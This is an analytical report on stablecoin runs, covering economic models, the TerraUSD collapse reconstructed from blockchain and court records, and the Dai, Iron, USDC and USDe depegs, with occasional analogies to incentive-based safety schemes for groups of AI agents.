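At the outset, the chance that the run will end in suspension is only about 0.004%. It rises with each hour that passes without a recovery, and UST holders decide when to leave by watching it. Suppose a holder values a working coin at 1 + φ dollars, where φ is the extra benefit of keeping it, and expects it to be worth ν dollars after a suspension. The holder leaves once the probability of suspension reaches

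φ/(1 + φ − ν).

A holder who gets an extra benefit of 5 cents from the coin and expects to be left with 10 cents after a suspension leaves once the probability of suspension reaches about 5%. A holder who gets an extra 20 cents and expects to be left with 80 cents waits until it reaches 50%. A holder who expects the coin to be worth more than a dollar even after a suspension never leaves.

Uhlig fitted the model to prices and redemptions at two-hour intervals, and inferred that most holders waited until suspension was quite likely. About 60% of UST was still in circulation after the suspension. The fit doesn't test the model because, as Uhlig acknowledges, some set of recovery chances and normal values will always match the data. A late exit also doesn't prove that a holder was willing to wait, since some coins may have been tied up in contracts and Terra limited redemptions.

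If Uhlig is right, variety among participants slows a run and gives an operator time to respond. AI agents built on one model might lack that variety.

### Profits that shrink when the issuer needs them

Reserves don't remove the problem if the issuer's income still depends on confidence. *Financial Intermediation with Fragile Seigniorage* (Li and Mayer, 2025) models coins backed by risky reserves that the issuer can sell easily. Unlike a bank, the issuer in this model can choose to let the coin's price fall. This assumption has some basis in practice, since Tether's terms allow the company to change its redemption rules without prior notice.

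When the reserves lose value, the issuer first sells some of them to buy back coins, which keeps the price at $1. If its net worth falls below a threshold, it lets the price drop, which passes part of its losses on to users. The coin is then less useful to them, and the issuer earns less seigniorage just when it needs income to rebuild its net worth. Li and Mayer call this an instability trap because an issuer that falls into it tends to stay there for a long time. Demand falls because the coin has become less useful, not because users are racing to leave before others, although the episode can look like a run.

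Li and Mayer calibrated the model to Tether's accounts for the end of 2024, when it held $143.7 billion of reserves against $136.6 billion of coins. The simulated issuer keeps the peg until it owes far more than it owns. By then, the total value of its coins has fallen by almost 60%. In the worst conditions, the price of each coin drops by about 30%.

In Li and Mayer's model, riskier reserves can make the coin more stable. Passing on larger losses would drive away more users, so the issuer has a stronger reason to shrink and keep the peg. In the calibration, the reserves have an annual volatility of 7%, and the coin's volatility reaches about 3.5% at worst. Li and Mayer's formula puts this worst case at 3.8% if the reserves' volatility is 10%, and at 2.7% if it is 14%. Above about 17%, the issuer never breaks the peg. These figures hold the reserves' average return constant and assume that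 the issuer foresees how users will react. They also depend on how much users dislike price swings, which Li and Mayer had to assume because they could not measure it directly.

Requiring the issuer to keep a positive net worth achieves most of the available gain in stability. Requiring risk-free reserves as well adds little stability and makes users much worse off. Compared with no regulation, the two rules together cut the supply of coins by 73–88% and users' welfare by 60–70%. Capital helps because the issuer earns an outside return on it. That return doesn't fall when users lose confidence, so it is in effect exogenous backing for the issuer's income.

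In *Making Stablecoins Stable*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Li, Mancini-Griffoli and colleagues (2026) put more weight on safe reserves. They accept that such reserves reduce profits and may discourage firms from issuing coins at all. They therefore propose requiring issuers to hold a safe asset and giving them another source of income, such as interest on reserves at the central bank.

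### When everyone must buy back at once

Coins such as Dai start with more collateral than debt, but the way they enforce this margin can cause trouble. Klages-Mundt and Minca (2020), in *While Stability Lasts*, model a speculator who locks up ether, issues coins against it and sells them, in effect borrowing to bet that ether will rise. If the collateral falls below 150% of the debt, the system uses some of it to buy back and cancel coins.

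Suppose ether's price falls and leaves $140 of collateral behind 100 coins. The system must buy and cancel 20 coins, because $120 behind 80 coins would restore the 150% margin. But the basic model assumes that users always want $100 worth of coins in total, so once only 80 remain, each costs $1.25. The 20 coins cost $25, which leaves $115 behind the other 80, or 144%. The system must then buy 10 more, at $1.43 each. Under the model's formula, the collateral runs out in the fifth round of purchases, even if ether's price stays constant and there are no fees.

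Klages-Mundt and Minca describe a deleveraging spiral, in which a stablecoin becomes more expensive as its backing weakens. Dai's price rose this way in March 2020, when speculators had to pay premiums of more than 10% to buy it back. UST's price instead fell as its backing weakened.

In this model, such a coin provably has a stable regime and an unstable one. In the stable regime, the speculator has ample collateral and generally expands the supply of coins. In one example, ether is expected to gain 50% a year and has a one in a thousand chance each day of falling far enough to wipe out the speculator's collateral. The probability that the coin strays more than 10 cents from its peg is at most 4.2%, but only while the stable regime lasts. Losses on collateral, lower expectations for ether or more expensive buybacks can end it. In the unstable regime, the supply tends to shrink and the price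 tends to rise. If two systems differ only in their collateral, the one with less has the more volatile price.

The spiral weakens if users easily switch to other coins or if new speculators are always ready to issue more. With perfectly flexible demand, the 20 coins in the example would cost $20 and the first purchase would be enough. Neither condition helps if investors expect ether to fall, because then nobody wants to borrow against it. The system needs collateral whose price doesn't move with ether's, but Klages-Mundt and Minca point out that the available options depend on a central custodian, which decentralised coins were meant to avoid.

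A safety scheme for AI agents could create a similar squeeze. If every agent had to post a larger stake in one scarce token after an accident, their purchases would raise the token's price, and some careful agents might be unable to afford the stake.

### Promises and exchange-rate rules

So far, the platform in d'Avernas and colleagues' model has followed unchangeable code. If it can instead decide later whether to buy back coins, it has a reason to break its promise, because token holders would pay for the buyback while coin users would get part of the benefit. With a constant interest rate, the platform never buys back coins, and users who foresee this won't hold any. D'Avernas and colleagues propose a binding rule that raises the interest rate when too many coins are outstanding, which makes overissuing expensive.

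Full reserves don't solve this problem by themselves. The published version, *Can Stablecoins Be Stable?* (2026), describes promises to buy back coins as "not credible" even under full collateralisation. An issuer that earns interest on its reserves may prefer to hold more reserves, and so keep more coins in circulation, than it promised. In the 2022 version, letting many independent users issue fully backed coins solves the problem, because they buy back coins whenever it is profitable and the platform can't stop them.

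Redemption at a fixed price can itself encourage a run if reserves don't cover every coin. Suppose a system holds $80 against 100 coins and redeems each for $1. If holders redeem 50 coins, $30 remains for the other 50, or 60 cents each, so holders gain by redeeming early. If the system had instead committed to paying 80 cents per coin whenever redemptions were unusually high, the first 50 coins would take $40 and leave $40 for the rest, and nobody would gain by going first.

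According to d'Avernas and colleagues, Routledge and Zetlin-Jones (2021) show that a binding commitment to adjust the exchange rate can prevent self-fulfilling runs on partly backed currencies, much as suspending withdrawals does in Diamond and Dybvig's bank model. The rule lets the coin's price move in some circumstances, and this makes those circumstances less likely to arise. But holders must believe that the system will follow the rule, and a late, improvised cut in the redemption price could frighten them instead.

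Molinet and Filos-Ratsikas (2026), in *A Theoretical Approach to Stablecoin Design via Price Windows*, analyse systems that always sell a coin at one fixed price and redeem it at another. They show that, without some further mechanism, the coin can't be stable in both the short and the long run unless its reserves are already stable. If the two prices are close together, a speculator may drain the reserves by trading with the system. If they are far apart, the coin's market price can swing with the value of the reserves.

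### Beliefs, fundamentals and the data

*What Drives the (In)stability of a Stablecoin?* (Pongmala, Qin and colleagues, 2023) models several stablecoin designs as one game, in which users choose between selling, redeeming and holding. A coin with full dollar reserves has only one equilibrium, at the peg, whatever the state of the economy. A coin with partial dollar reserves has several equilibria, so the peg holds if people expect it to hold and can fail if they don't. Over-collateralised coins also have several equilibria in most conditions.

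For algorithmic coins such as UST, Pongmala and colleagues find that the peg is the only equilibrium in good conditions and impossible in poor ones. The system pays redeemers in a volatile token, which may lose value before they can sell it. In the model of d'Avernas and colleagues, an unbacked coin can be worthless even in good conditions. The results differ because Pongmala and colleagues let outside economic conditions affect what redeemers receive, while d'Avernas and colleagues derive the token's value entirely from the coin's own future. The second assumption seems closer to Terra, because most of LUNA's appeal depended on demand for UST. But LUNA probably had some separate value, since people also used it to run the Terra network.

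In some models, therefore, beliefs about other holders are enough to destroy an unbacked or partly backed coin. In Li and Mayer's model, by contrast, the issuer gets into trouble only after real losses on its reserves. Klages-Mundt and Minca's system can fail because of beliefs alone, but those beliefs are about ether, so reassuring people that others will stay would not help.

The records contradict some of the models' assumptions. In d'Avernas and colleagues' model, the peg breaks only when the companion token is worth nothing. But Pongmala and colleagues note that early in UST's collapse, LUNA's total market value still exceeded UST's, yet the peg did not recover. One likely reason is that LUNA's market value, calculated as its latest price times the number of tokens, overstated what holders could get by selling in large amounts. Another likely reason is that redemptions were delayed.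 Uhlig points out that if redemption had worked instantly, UST should not have traded below a dollar.

Li and Mayer's model has trouble explaining a brief loss of confidence like Tether's in May 2022, when the coin slipped below its peg and recovered within a couple of days. In their calibration, the coin stays at exactly $1 until the issuer is deeply insolvent, and an issuer that falls into the trap takes a long time to escape.

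### Outside support and design rules

Every design needs something that its own incentives can't supply.

| Design | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|
| Unbacked coin with a companion token | Continued growth in demand, with no very large fall |
| Partly backed coin | Confidence among holders, or a redemption rule that the issuer can't change |
| Coin with extra crypto collateral | Investors who expect the collateral to hold its value, and new speculators or flexible demand in a crisis |
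| Fully backed coin | Safe reserves, buyers for them, and some way to hold the issuer to its promise |

In *Stablecoins have another weakness*, DL News reported on Massachusetts Institute of Technology research that found major stablecoins rely on intermediaries in the US government debt market to hold their pegs.

None of these papers discusses AI agents, but they suggest that an operator should fund rewards for safety from income that doesn't depend on how many agents are currently safe. Client fees in the repair market do depend on this. A reward that depends on new clients continually joining is even less reliable, since it could disappear when growth stops, before any agent has become careless.

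The terms for withdrawing a stake matter as much as the reward for keeping it in place. If agents can withdraw, the last to do so should recover as much as the first, or a rumour could start a rush to withdraw. The operator should also fix these terms in advance and give up the power to change them. Paying rewards and returning stakes will be most expensive for the operator in a crisis, when agents have the most reason to doubt that it will do so.

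## Transaction records of the TerraUSD collapse

Terra ran on a public blockchain, so UST's collapse is unusually easy to reconstruct. Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2023), in *Anatomy of a Run*, combined 228 million blockchain transactions with trading data from exchanges. They concluded that a subsidised interest rate had made the system fragile and that a few large holders began the run.

### Anchor's subsidised interest

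People held UST mainly for the interest it earned. Anchor, a savings and lending service on Terra's blockchain, opened in March 2021 and paid depositors about 19.5% a year. Similar services paid 2–3% on other major stablecoins in early 2022. Just before the crash, Anchor held about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion UST in existence.

Borrowers would normally fund the interest on deposits, but Anchor subsidised its borrowers too, paying them in its own tokens. After these subsidies, borrowing from Anchor always cost less than deposits there earned, so a user could borrow UST, deposit it straight back and keep the difference. Liu and colleagues found that such loans made up at least 20% of Anchor's lending, and often as much as 60%.

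Terraform Labs, the company behind Terra, and a foundation linked to it covered the shortfall. They put $71 million into Anchor's reserve in July 2021 and $510 million in February 2022, and raised both sums by exchanging LUNA for new UST. Terra was thus paying people to hold UST, using money whose value depended on people holding UST. By April 2022, the subsidy cost $6 million a day, a rate at which $510 million lasts 85 days.

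Holders of ANC, Anchor's own token, voted on the interest rate but had little reason to lower it, because their income grew with deposits while LUNA holders bore much of the risk. In March 2022 they agreed to let the rate fall, but only from 1 May and by at most 1.5 percentage points a month. At that pace, the rate would have taken 11 months to reach 3%.

Terraform also created most of the UST itself. Liu and colleagues found that 26 addresses (accounts on the blockchain) made 90% of the exchanges of LUNA for new UST, and traced nearly all of these addresses to Terraform. From late 2021, UST usually traded a quarter to half a percent above $1, but creating it cost a fee of about 1%, so outside traders usually couldn't profit from doing so. Terraform therefore did most of the work in this half of the mechanism, which was supposed to run on incentives.

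### The rescue of May 2021

UST had lost its peg twice before, in May 2021 and, briefly, in January 2022. The first episode was more serious. On 19 May, China announced a crackdown on cryptocurrencies and LUNA fell from $16 to $4. Large depositors withdrew from Anchor, and UST fell to about 10% below its peg. UST returned to $1 within days.

Do Kwon, Terraform's co-founder, claimed that the Terra protocol had restored the peg on its own, and many investors seem to have believed him. Withdrawals from Anchor slowed and new deposits resumed. Some commentators blamed the episode on Terra's redemption limit of $20 million a day. Terra's voters raised the limit to $135 million and cut the basic redemption fee from 2% to 0.5%. A year later, the UST market was about nine times as large.

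The recovery had involved secret help. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Do Kwon Pleads Guilty To Fraud* (2025) that the protocol had failed to restore the peg, and that Kwon had then arranged for a trading firm to buy large amounts of UST. Liu and colleagues found traces of this support on the blockchain. Four addresses bought 135 million UST on Curve, an exchange where large holders swap one stablecoin for another. Terraform itself made nearly all the redemptions of UST for LUNA and presumably kept the LUNA. Ordinary traders would have sold the LUNA for a profit, pushing its price down further.

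The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) identified the trading firm as Jump Trading. In December 2024, Jump's subsidiary Tai Mo Shan agreed to pay about $123 million to settle SEC claims that it had misled investors by spending $20 million to support UST. Tai Mo Shan neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to The Block's *SEC fines Jump Trading subsidiary $123 million for propping up TerraUSD stablecoin* (2024). Jump had also received tokens from Terraform at a steep discount, and the SEC put its gain at $1.28 billion (Fortune, 2023).

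The SEC won a civil fraud case against Terraform and Kwon, as FX News Group's *Tai Mo Shan to pay $123M for misleading investors about stability* noted. Kwon pleaded guilty to conspiracy and wire fraud in August 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that December. In 2026, a court ruled that Jump must face most of a proposed class action by investors, according to Law360's *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims*, but it has not decided whether their claims are true.

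The purchases' contribution to the recovery is less certain. The settlement concerned $20 million of buying, while the SEC's earlier lawsuit alleged net purchases of more than 62 million UST. The four addresses bought more than twice that amount, though not necessarily all for Jump. UST might conceivably have recovered without any of these purchases, but investors who did not know about them could not judge what the recovery meant.

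Suppose, using invented numbers, that investors see a 50% chance that the incentives are sound. They expect a sound system to recover from such a shock 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. A recovery should then raise their confidence to 75%. But if a hidden buyer would have restored the peg in either case, their confidence should stay at 50%. An operator that quietly corrected lapses among its AI agents, and then reported that the incentives had held, would mislead its clients in the same way.

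### The run of May 2022

LUNA peaked at $119 on 5 April 2022 and then fell along with other cryptocurrencies. In the second half of April, fewer people joined Anchor and more left. Anchor's planned interest rate cut took effect on 1 May.

At about 5 a.m. UTC on 7 May, an address that analysts call wallet A withdrew 45 million UST from Anchor and sent it to Binance, a large crypto exchange. Around noon, wallet B moved 175 million UST to the Ethereum network but did not sell it. Wallet A made several more withdrawals during the day. At 9:44 p.m., Terraform took 150 million UST out of its usual trading pool on Curve, because it planned to open a new pool there. Four minutes later, wallet A withdrew its last 85 million UST and sold it all on Curve in one trade.

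That sale pushed UST 0.8% below its peg. Other large holders then sold, including wallet B, which sold 150 million UST, and the gap reached 2.5%. Terraform's trading bots then narrowed it to 0.5%. The two wallets had together withdrawn about 375 million UST, roughly 3% of Anchor's deposits.

Terraform's removal of UST from Curve should not have alarmed anyone, since it did not reduce the amount of other stablecoins that sellers could take from the pool. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may still have helped to coordinate the run, because even a harmless event can do so when the system is already weak. A newspaper story plays the same role in Diamond's account of bank runs.

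For two days, UST stayed close to $1. Terraform and its foundation, the Luna Foundation Guard, spent about $2.5 billion on UST and LUNA, mostly from a reserve of bitcoin. This backstop had exogenous backing, but it was worth only about 14% of the UST in circulation. Traders knew roughly how large it was, so they had reason to doubt that it would be enough. Kwon had described the foundation as independent, but prosecutors said that he controlled it and misappropriated hundreds of millions of dollars from it, which left traders with less protection than they had been promised.

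Late on 9 May, LUNA's total market value fell to the level of the UST supply, and UST dropped to $0.75. Many people on social media took this to mean that LUNA could no longer cover UST. In theory, reaching that level should not matter, because informed investors would already have treated UST as a claim on the system's value. Liu and colleagues think it gave holders another signal to leave. The timing fits, although falling confidence could also have pushed both prices down at once.

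By the end of 13 May, UST was trading below $0.20 and less than 2 billion UST remained in Anchor. Users had redeemed 7.42 billion UST, worth $4.65 billion at market prices, for LUNA. Between 11 and 13 May, the supply of LUNA rose from under 1 billion tokens to 5.89 trillion, and its price fell from $50 to about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Terra's validators, the operators who confirm transactions, halted the blockchain on 13 May.

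The new tokens also threatened control of the network, because each LUNA carried one vote. Anyone who redeemed enough UST for new LUNA could outvote the existing holders, so Terraform redeemed a large amount itself to keep its position. Similarly, if a safety scheme let AI agents vote in proportion to their stakes and the stake token collapsed, a newcomer could cheaply buy enough votes to rewrite the safety rules.

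### Who left first and who lost most

Liu and colleagues calculated how much each Anchor depositor lost between 6 and 13 May, leaving out exchanges and other intermediaries.

| UST in Anchor before the run | Addresses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 43,885 | 76% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 63,360 | 60% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 40,688 | 46% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 10,397 | 37% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 1,230 | 32% |
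| Over 10 million | 109 | 27% |

The largest depositors started withdrawing from Anchor first and had taken out almost everything by the end of 12 May. Those with 1,000 to 10,000 UST started almost two days later and still had about half of their money there at that point. The smallest depositors, on average, kept adding money until 10 May, perhaps because they thought UST was cheap.

Owners who had used several exchanges or moved tokens between blockchains also tended to lose less. But size, experience and the age of an address together explain only about 12% of the variation in losses, so losses also depended heavily on luck or on things Liu and colleagues could not measure.

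Older addresses lost more than newer ones of similar size. One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that their owners had lived through May 2021 and believed they had seen the system work. If so, the secret rescue did the most harm to the people it misled. The owners may also have been more committed to Terra.

Depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's bank have to guess what others will do, but on Terra anyone could watch large withdrawals as they happened. Liu and colleagues argue that this visibility helped holders coordinate their exit and made the run faster. Wallet B's record fits the argument, since its owner moved the coins at noon but sold only after others had started selling and the price had dropped. However, the blockchain does not show what the owner was watching. Falling prices or social media posts could have produced the same sequence, and there was no similar run on a private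 ledger to compare it with.

The same public information did little to help small depositors, who may have lacked the skill or time to interpret it. LLM agents might differ less in skill and available time. If they all monitored the same ledger and understood it equally well, they might exit within minutes, whereas people took several days. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that transparency will make a group of agents more stable.

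### Why traders did not restore the peg

*How Algorithmic Stablecoins Fail* (Kurovskiy and Rostova, 2023) finds that for much of the collapse, traders could not redeem UST for anything close to $1 worth of LUNA. This weakened their incentive to buy UST when it fell to prices such as $0.75. The basic 0.5% fee applied only up to a daily redemption limit, which had been $293 million since February 2022. At that rate, redeeming all the UST in circulation would have taken about two months. Once redemptions passed the limit, the fee rose steeply. It averaged 20% during the collapse and peaked at 59%.

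The fee put a ceiling on UST's price. When the fee was 40%, the ceiling was 60 cents. Kurovskiy and Rostova found that the market price followed this ceiling closely on 9 and 10 May. Uhlig, by contrast, models holders as able to redeem at $1.

The rising fee made redemptions strategic substitutes, because each trader received less when others also redeemed. This slowed the creation of new LUNA, but also the trade that was supposed to restore the peg.

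On 12 May, Terra lifted the limit and fees fell, but UST did not recover. By then, redemption was risky because a trader had to receive LUNA, move it to an exchange and sell it, and over the last two days LUNA's price fell by an average of 3% every ten minutes. Terra also calculated how much LUNA to pay out using the median of prices submitted by its validators, and this on-chain price differed from the price on Binance by as much as 70%. If it was 70% too high, a trader who redeemed one UST received LUNA worth 59 cents, even with no fee.

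Kurovskiy and Rostova estimated that traders could make profits of 200–400% by correcting the price in the final hours, assuming that each trade took ten minutes to complete. Yet the 100 most active arbitrageurs, the traders who specialised in this trade, made 40–60% of redemptions on 11 May and less than 20% by 13 May. Their share may have fallen partly because other holders were redeeming more, but the decline is consistent with the risk having grown faster than the reward. Raising the bonus for safe behaviour in a crisis might fail for the same reason if AI agents doubted that they would collect it.

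Kurovskiy and Rostova also built a small model of a holder who wants to sell UST and a trader who might buy it. When they cut the redemption fee from 32.5% to 28.5% but made the proceeds much more uncertain, UST's price in the model fell from 44 to 37 cents. They chose these values to resemble the collapse, so the model shows that their explanation is coherent but does not test it.

Most people who left Anchor never used the redemption system. Kurovskiy and Rostova estimate that holders sold at least 7 billion UST on exchanges, although they would generally have lost less by redeeming it. They attribute this choice to inexperience, while Liu and colleagues point to the fees and the uncertain price of LUNA. Alameda Research, a trading firm, redeemed more than any other Anchor depositor. It had close ties to the exchange FTX, where it could probably sell LUNA more easily than others could.

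Kurovskiy and Rostova count 4.9 billion UST redeemed, while the total in Liu and colleagues' data is 7.42 billion. Gaps in Kurovskiy and Rostova's records may explain some of the difference. Both totals are well below the roughly 12 billion UST that left Anchor or was there before the run.

### When the price stopped correcting itself

Joshi (2025), in *Arbitrage Effectiveness and Stablecoin Run*, tried to identify when traders stopped correcting UST's price. He measured the gap *d* between UST's price and $1 at each trade on Binance, and estimated how much of it remained at the next trade:

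*d*(next trade) = α + β × *d*(this trade) + error.

If α is close to zero and β is 0.6, a gap of 1 cent shrinks to about 0.6 cents at the next trade and 0.36 cents at the one after. If β is 1, the gap doesn't tend to shrink.

From 4 to 6 May, β was between 0.60 and 0.88. On 7 May it began rising around noon and reached 1 at about 5 p.m. Its daily value stayed at 1 for the rest of the collapse. By this measure, the correction failed 48 hours before UST's steep fall on 9 May and almost five hours before wallet A's large sale on Curve.

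On Binance, the average value of standing offers to buy UST also fell, from $6.4 million in the first six days of May to $3.7 million on 7 May, while offers to sell rose from $6.6 million to $10.7 million. From about 8 p.m. that day, Coinbase, a smaller market for UST, did not have enough buyers for a $1 million sale at any price.

Joshi blames the failure on rising transaction charges and the falling price of LUNA, which made the correcting trade more expensive and riskier. LUNA's price had a much stronger effect after 7 May than on that day. But all the factors in his analysis together explain only about 5% of the minute-by-minute changes in UST's price.

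His figures also allow the interpretation that ordinary buyers may have lost confidence first, before traders had seriously tried the redemption mechanism, though neither paper draws this conclusion. Before 7 May, the typical gap was only 0.01 or 0.02 cents, far too small for anyone to profit from redemption after paying the 0.5% fee. The traders who closed those gaps must have been buying and selling on exchanges because they regarded UST as worth a dollar. On 7 and 8 May, the estimated lasting gap was just over half a cent, about the size of the fee, and Kurovskiy and Rostova saw few redemptions until 10 May.

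In either case, the speed of correction changed well before the price fell sharply. An operator of AI agents could, for example, track how quickly agents return to safe behaviour after a lapse, as well as how often they lapse. It is unclear how reliable such a warning would be, because Joshi found this one in hindsight, and a useful warning must also not appear when no run is coming.

### Competing explanations

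Liu and colleagues consider it unlikely that a single trader attacked UST for profit, as a popular theory holds, because many large holders left through several exchanges. They can't rule out an attack, since most addresses are anonymous and someone may have placed private bets on a collapse. The timing of wallet A's last sale looks suspicious because it came just four minutes after Terraform had withdrawn UST from the same pool. But wallet A had begun withdrawing almost 17 hours earlier, and Joshi found that Anchor lost about 1 billion UST that day, far more than the two wallets took out. If there was an attack, it could succeed only because selling about 2% of UST's coins was enough to make it collapse.

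Weak fundamentals made UST an attractive target. Its main attraction for holders was a subsidy that Terra could not afford, and LUNA had been falling for a month. However, UST had survived for weeks under much the same conditions, so weak fundamentals do not explain why the run began on 7 May.

A panic could explain the timing, because holders had good reason to leave once they expected others to leave. Panic is hard to separate from fundamentals here, since much of LUNA's value came from expectations about Terra's future. Liu and colleagues favour a combination of the two, as in Goldstein and Pauzner's model, where worsening conditions make a run possible and a visible event prompts holders to leave together.

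The redemption limit poorly explains why the run started, because heavy redemptions came only after UST had lost its peg. It explains much better why UST failed to recover between 9 and 11 May. Removing the limit earlier might have helped, but it might also have flooded the market with LUNA sooner.

These explanations mostly address different stages of the collapse, so several can be true. Deciding how much each mattered would require comparable cases in which some of the causes were absent. The closest case is May 2021, when UST recovered, but the supply of UST was much smaller then, the support was secret and Terraform kept the LUNA it received. Liu and colleagues think the smaller supply and the secrecy both helped, but a single comparison can't show which was essential.

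One collapse is enough to disprove the idea that someone will always correct a failure if the profit for doing so is large. It can't show how often such systems fail, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that this run was inevitable. Fraud makes it even harder to generalise from Terra. If investors had known who restored the peg in 2021, they might have left while UST was small, and the same incentives would have failed at a much lower cost.

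## Other stablecoin failures and recoveries

Six other stablecoin episodes combined backing and shocks differently from UST's collapse, and four of the six coins returned to their pegs.

| Coin | Backing | Shock | Furthest from $1 | Time off the peg | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai, March 2020 | Ether worth more than the coins | Ether lost about 40% in a day | Above $1.10 | Weeks | Recovered after emergency changes |
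| Iron, June 2021 | 75% USDC, 25% its own token | Large sales of that token | Below $0.75 | Permanent | Settled near $0.75 |
| USDC, March 2023 | Cash and U.S. government debt | Failure of a bank that held some of the cash | $0.87–0.88 | About three days | Recovered after authorities protected the deposits |
| USDe, October 2025 | Crypto-assets and offsetting futures | Market crash and faults at one exchange | Below $0.66, on that exchange | Under an hour | Recovered, and the exchange compensated users |
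| xUSD, November 2025 | An investment fund | Reported loss of $93 million | $0.06 | Permanent | Issuer suspended withdrawals |
| USD1, November 2026 | Dollar reserves, according to its issuer | Crash of the issuer's other token | $0.94 | Brief | Recovered as traders redeemed coins |

### Dai's failed auctions

On 12 March 2020, ether lost about 40% of its value. Dai's system began auctioning the ether of borrowers who no longer had enough collateral, and bidders had to pay in Dai. But the Ethereum network was so congested that many automated bids never arrived, and some auctions had a single serious bidder, who won the ether for almost nothing. Bidders took about $8 million of ether this way, and the system was left roughly 5 million Dai short. As on Terra, a large profit was available, but too few traders could collect it.

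Borrowers also needed Dai to repay their debts, so its price rose above $1, as in Klages-Mundt and Minca's deleveraging spiral. Holders of MKR, the token used to vote on Dai's rules, covered the shortfall by creating and selling new MKR. This backstop was endogenous, but it worked because the shortfall was only a small fraction of MKR's total value. MKR holders also voted to accept USDC as collateral, which let borrowers create Dai without betting on ether.

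As a repair after an earlier crisis, the system let anyone swap USDC for Dai one for one. This kept Dai close to $1 in ordinary times, but it also tied Dai to USDC. *In the Shadow of Bank Runs*, a Federal Reserve analysis by Du, Sonawane and Watsky (2025), traces how such swaps passed USDC's trouble on to Dai and two other coins in March 2023.

### What Iron's partial reserve saved

Iron was closer to UST in design. USDC backed about 75% of each coin, and TITAN, a token that Iron's operator created, backed the rest. *Runs on Algorithmic Stablecoins* (Adams and Ibert, 2022), a Federal Reserve note, reconstructed Iron's collapse from transactions on the Polygon blockchain.

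TITAN's price rose more than 600% in a week, then fell from $60 to nothing within hours on 16 June 2021, after several very large sales. Iron's system valued TITAN at its average price over the previous ten minutes, which lagged far behind the market. If the average was $50 while TITAN was selling for $30, a user could create one IRON from 75 cents of USDC and 0.005 TITAN, which the system counted as 25 cents but cost only 15. The user paid 90 cents for a coin that might still sell for nearly $1, and each such sale pushed IRON's price down. Redeeming an IRON also returned only 90 cents, so traders had no reason to buy it above that price.

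Whenever IRON fell below $1, a rule raised the share of USDC required to create new IRON, but by only a quarter of a percentage point an hour, so going from 75% to 100% would have taken 100 hours. Iron's operator tried to defend the peg by buying TITAN with spare reserves. TITAN rose briefly, and then the run resumed, presumably because the operator had spent those reserves.

IRON briefly fell below the roughly 75 cents of USDC behind each coin, then settled at about that level. It kept its exogenous backing, USDC, but lost its endogenous backing, TITAN. Iron's redemption terms probably helped, because the system paid each redeemer only that coin's share of the USDC. Each withdrawal therefore left about 75 cents behind every remaining coin, and holders who left early could gain only more of TITAN's remaining value, not other holders' USDC.

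Large accounts still left early and sold almost everything, while the smallest were net buyers during the run, much as on Terra.

The same operator ran the same code on another blockchain, with a token called STEEL in TITAN's role, and that version kept its peg. STEEL also fell on 16 June, but less abruptly and with much less selling. Adams and Ibert conclude that a general loss of trust in Iron's mechanism did not cause the run, and they point instead to the bubble in TITAN and the large sales that ended it. The second version had the same flaws but did not face the same shock. An operator watching only that version would have seen no sign of the danger, which is a reason not to trust a group of AI agents merely because an identical group has behaved well elsewhere.

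### Why USDC recovered

Circle, which issues USDC, had $3.3 billion in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed on 10 March 2023. *Stablecoins and Crypto Shocks*, from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, puts USDC's lowest price at 88 cents.

USDC had about $40 billion of reserves, so the deposits in doubt were roughly 8% of the total. If Circle had lost all of them, each coin would still have had about 92 cents behind it. The price of 88 cents means that holders either feared further losses or would accept less than that to sell immediately. Banks were closed for the weekend, so traders who bought USDC below a dollar couldn't redeem it for cash as usual.

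On Sunday, the U.S. Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer announced that all of the bank's depositors would have access to all their money the next day, even though deposit insurance normally covered only $250,000 per depositor. USDC returned to about $1 on Monday, when redemptions resumed.

Most of USDC's reserves were sound and did not depend on confidence in USDC, which limited the possible loss. The public backstop then removed the remaining doubt about the deposits, and traders brought the price back to a dollar. Circle had also promised to cover any shortfall, so USDC might have recovered without the authorities, but perhaps more slowly. The rescue was discretionary, like the central bank lending that worried Diamond and Dybvig. It was aimed at the banking system, and USDC holders benefited because their issuer happened to be a depositor.

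Researchers disagree about how far the effects of the USDC depeg spread. *Tracing Stablecoin Contagion during the USDC Depeg* (2026) describes contagion reaching Dai and another coin, FRAX, through direct or indirect collateral links, while some users moved into Tether's coin. Relative to their size, accounts with low and medium wealth adjusted more than wealthy ones. This differs from the pattern on Terra and Iron, though the size of an account's adjustment doesn't show whether it left later.

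*Stability Anchors and Risk Amplifiers* (2026) finds that USDC transmitted little more stress than a weighted mix of three other coins, and treats this as causal evidence that coins backed by ordinary currency stabilise the market even when a bank fails. That conclusion is too strong, because the significance test ranks USDC among only four coins and so could not have produced a p-value below 0.25. The method would also understate USDC's effect if its trouble had unsettled the comparison coins.

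### When the price is wrong, and when the rules ignore it

USDe's fall in October 2025 was mostly a failure of one marketplace. Ethena, its issuer, holds crypto-assets and sells futures against them, so gains on one offset losses on the other. During a market crash on 10 October, USDe fell below 66 cents on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, but stayed much closer to $1 elsewhere, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). Ethena's chief executive, Guy Young, objected to calling this a depeg.

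A trader who could buy USDe at 66 cents on Binance and sell it for about $1 elsewhere would have made roughly 50%. Oramas (2025), in *Binance Pays $283M to Users After Temporary Depeg*, reported that overloaded systems had shut out market makers and hampered trading between exchanges. Binance acknowledged "technical issues" but said that USDe had not caused the crash, a conclusion in its own interest. By its account, the wider market reached its low at about 21:20 UTC, before USDe's severe fall began after 21:36.

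Binance's compensation covered the 40 minutes from 21:36 to 22:16 and included users who had pledged USDe or two other affected tokens as collateral. According to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025), the company paid about $283 million, then promised another $300 million for users who had suffered forced sales and $100 million in loans to institutions. This backstop compensated users for their losses but did not restore the price, which had already recovered, most likely because traders could reach the exchange again.

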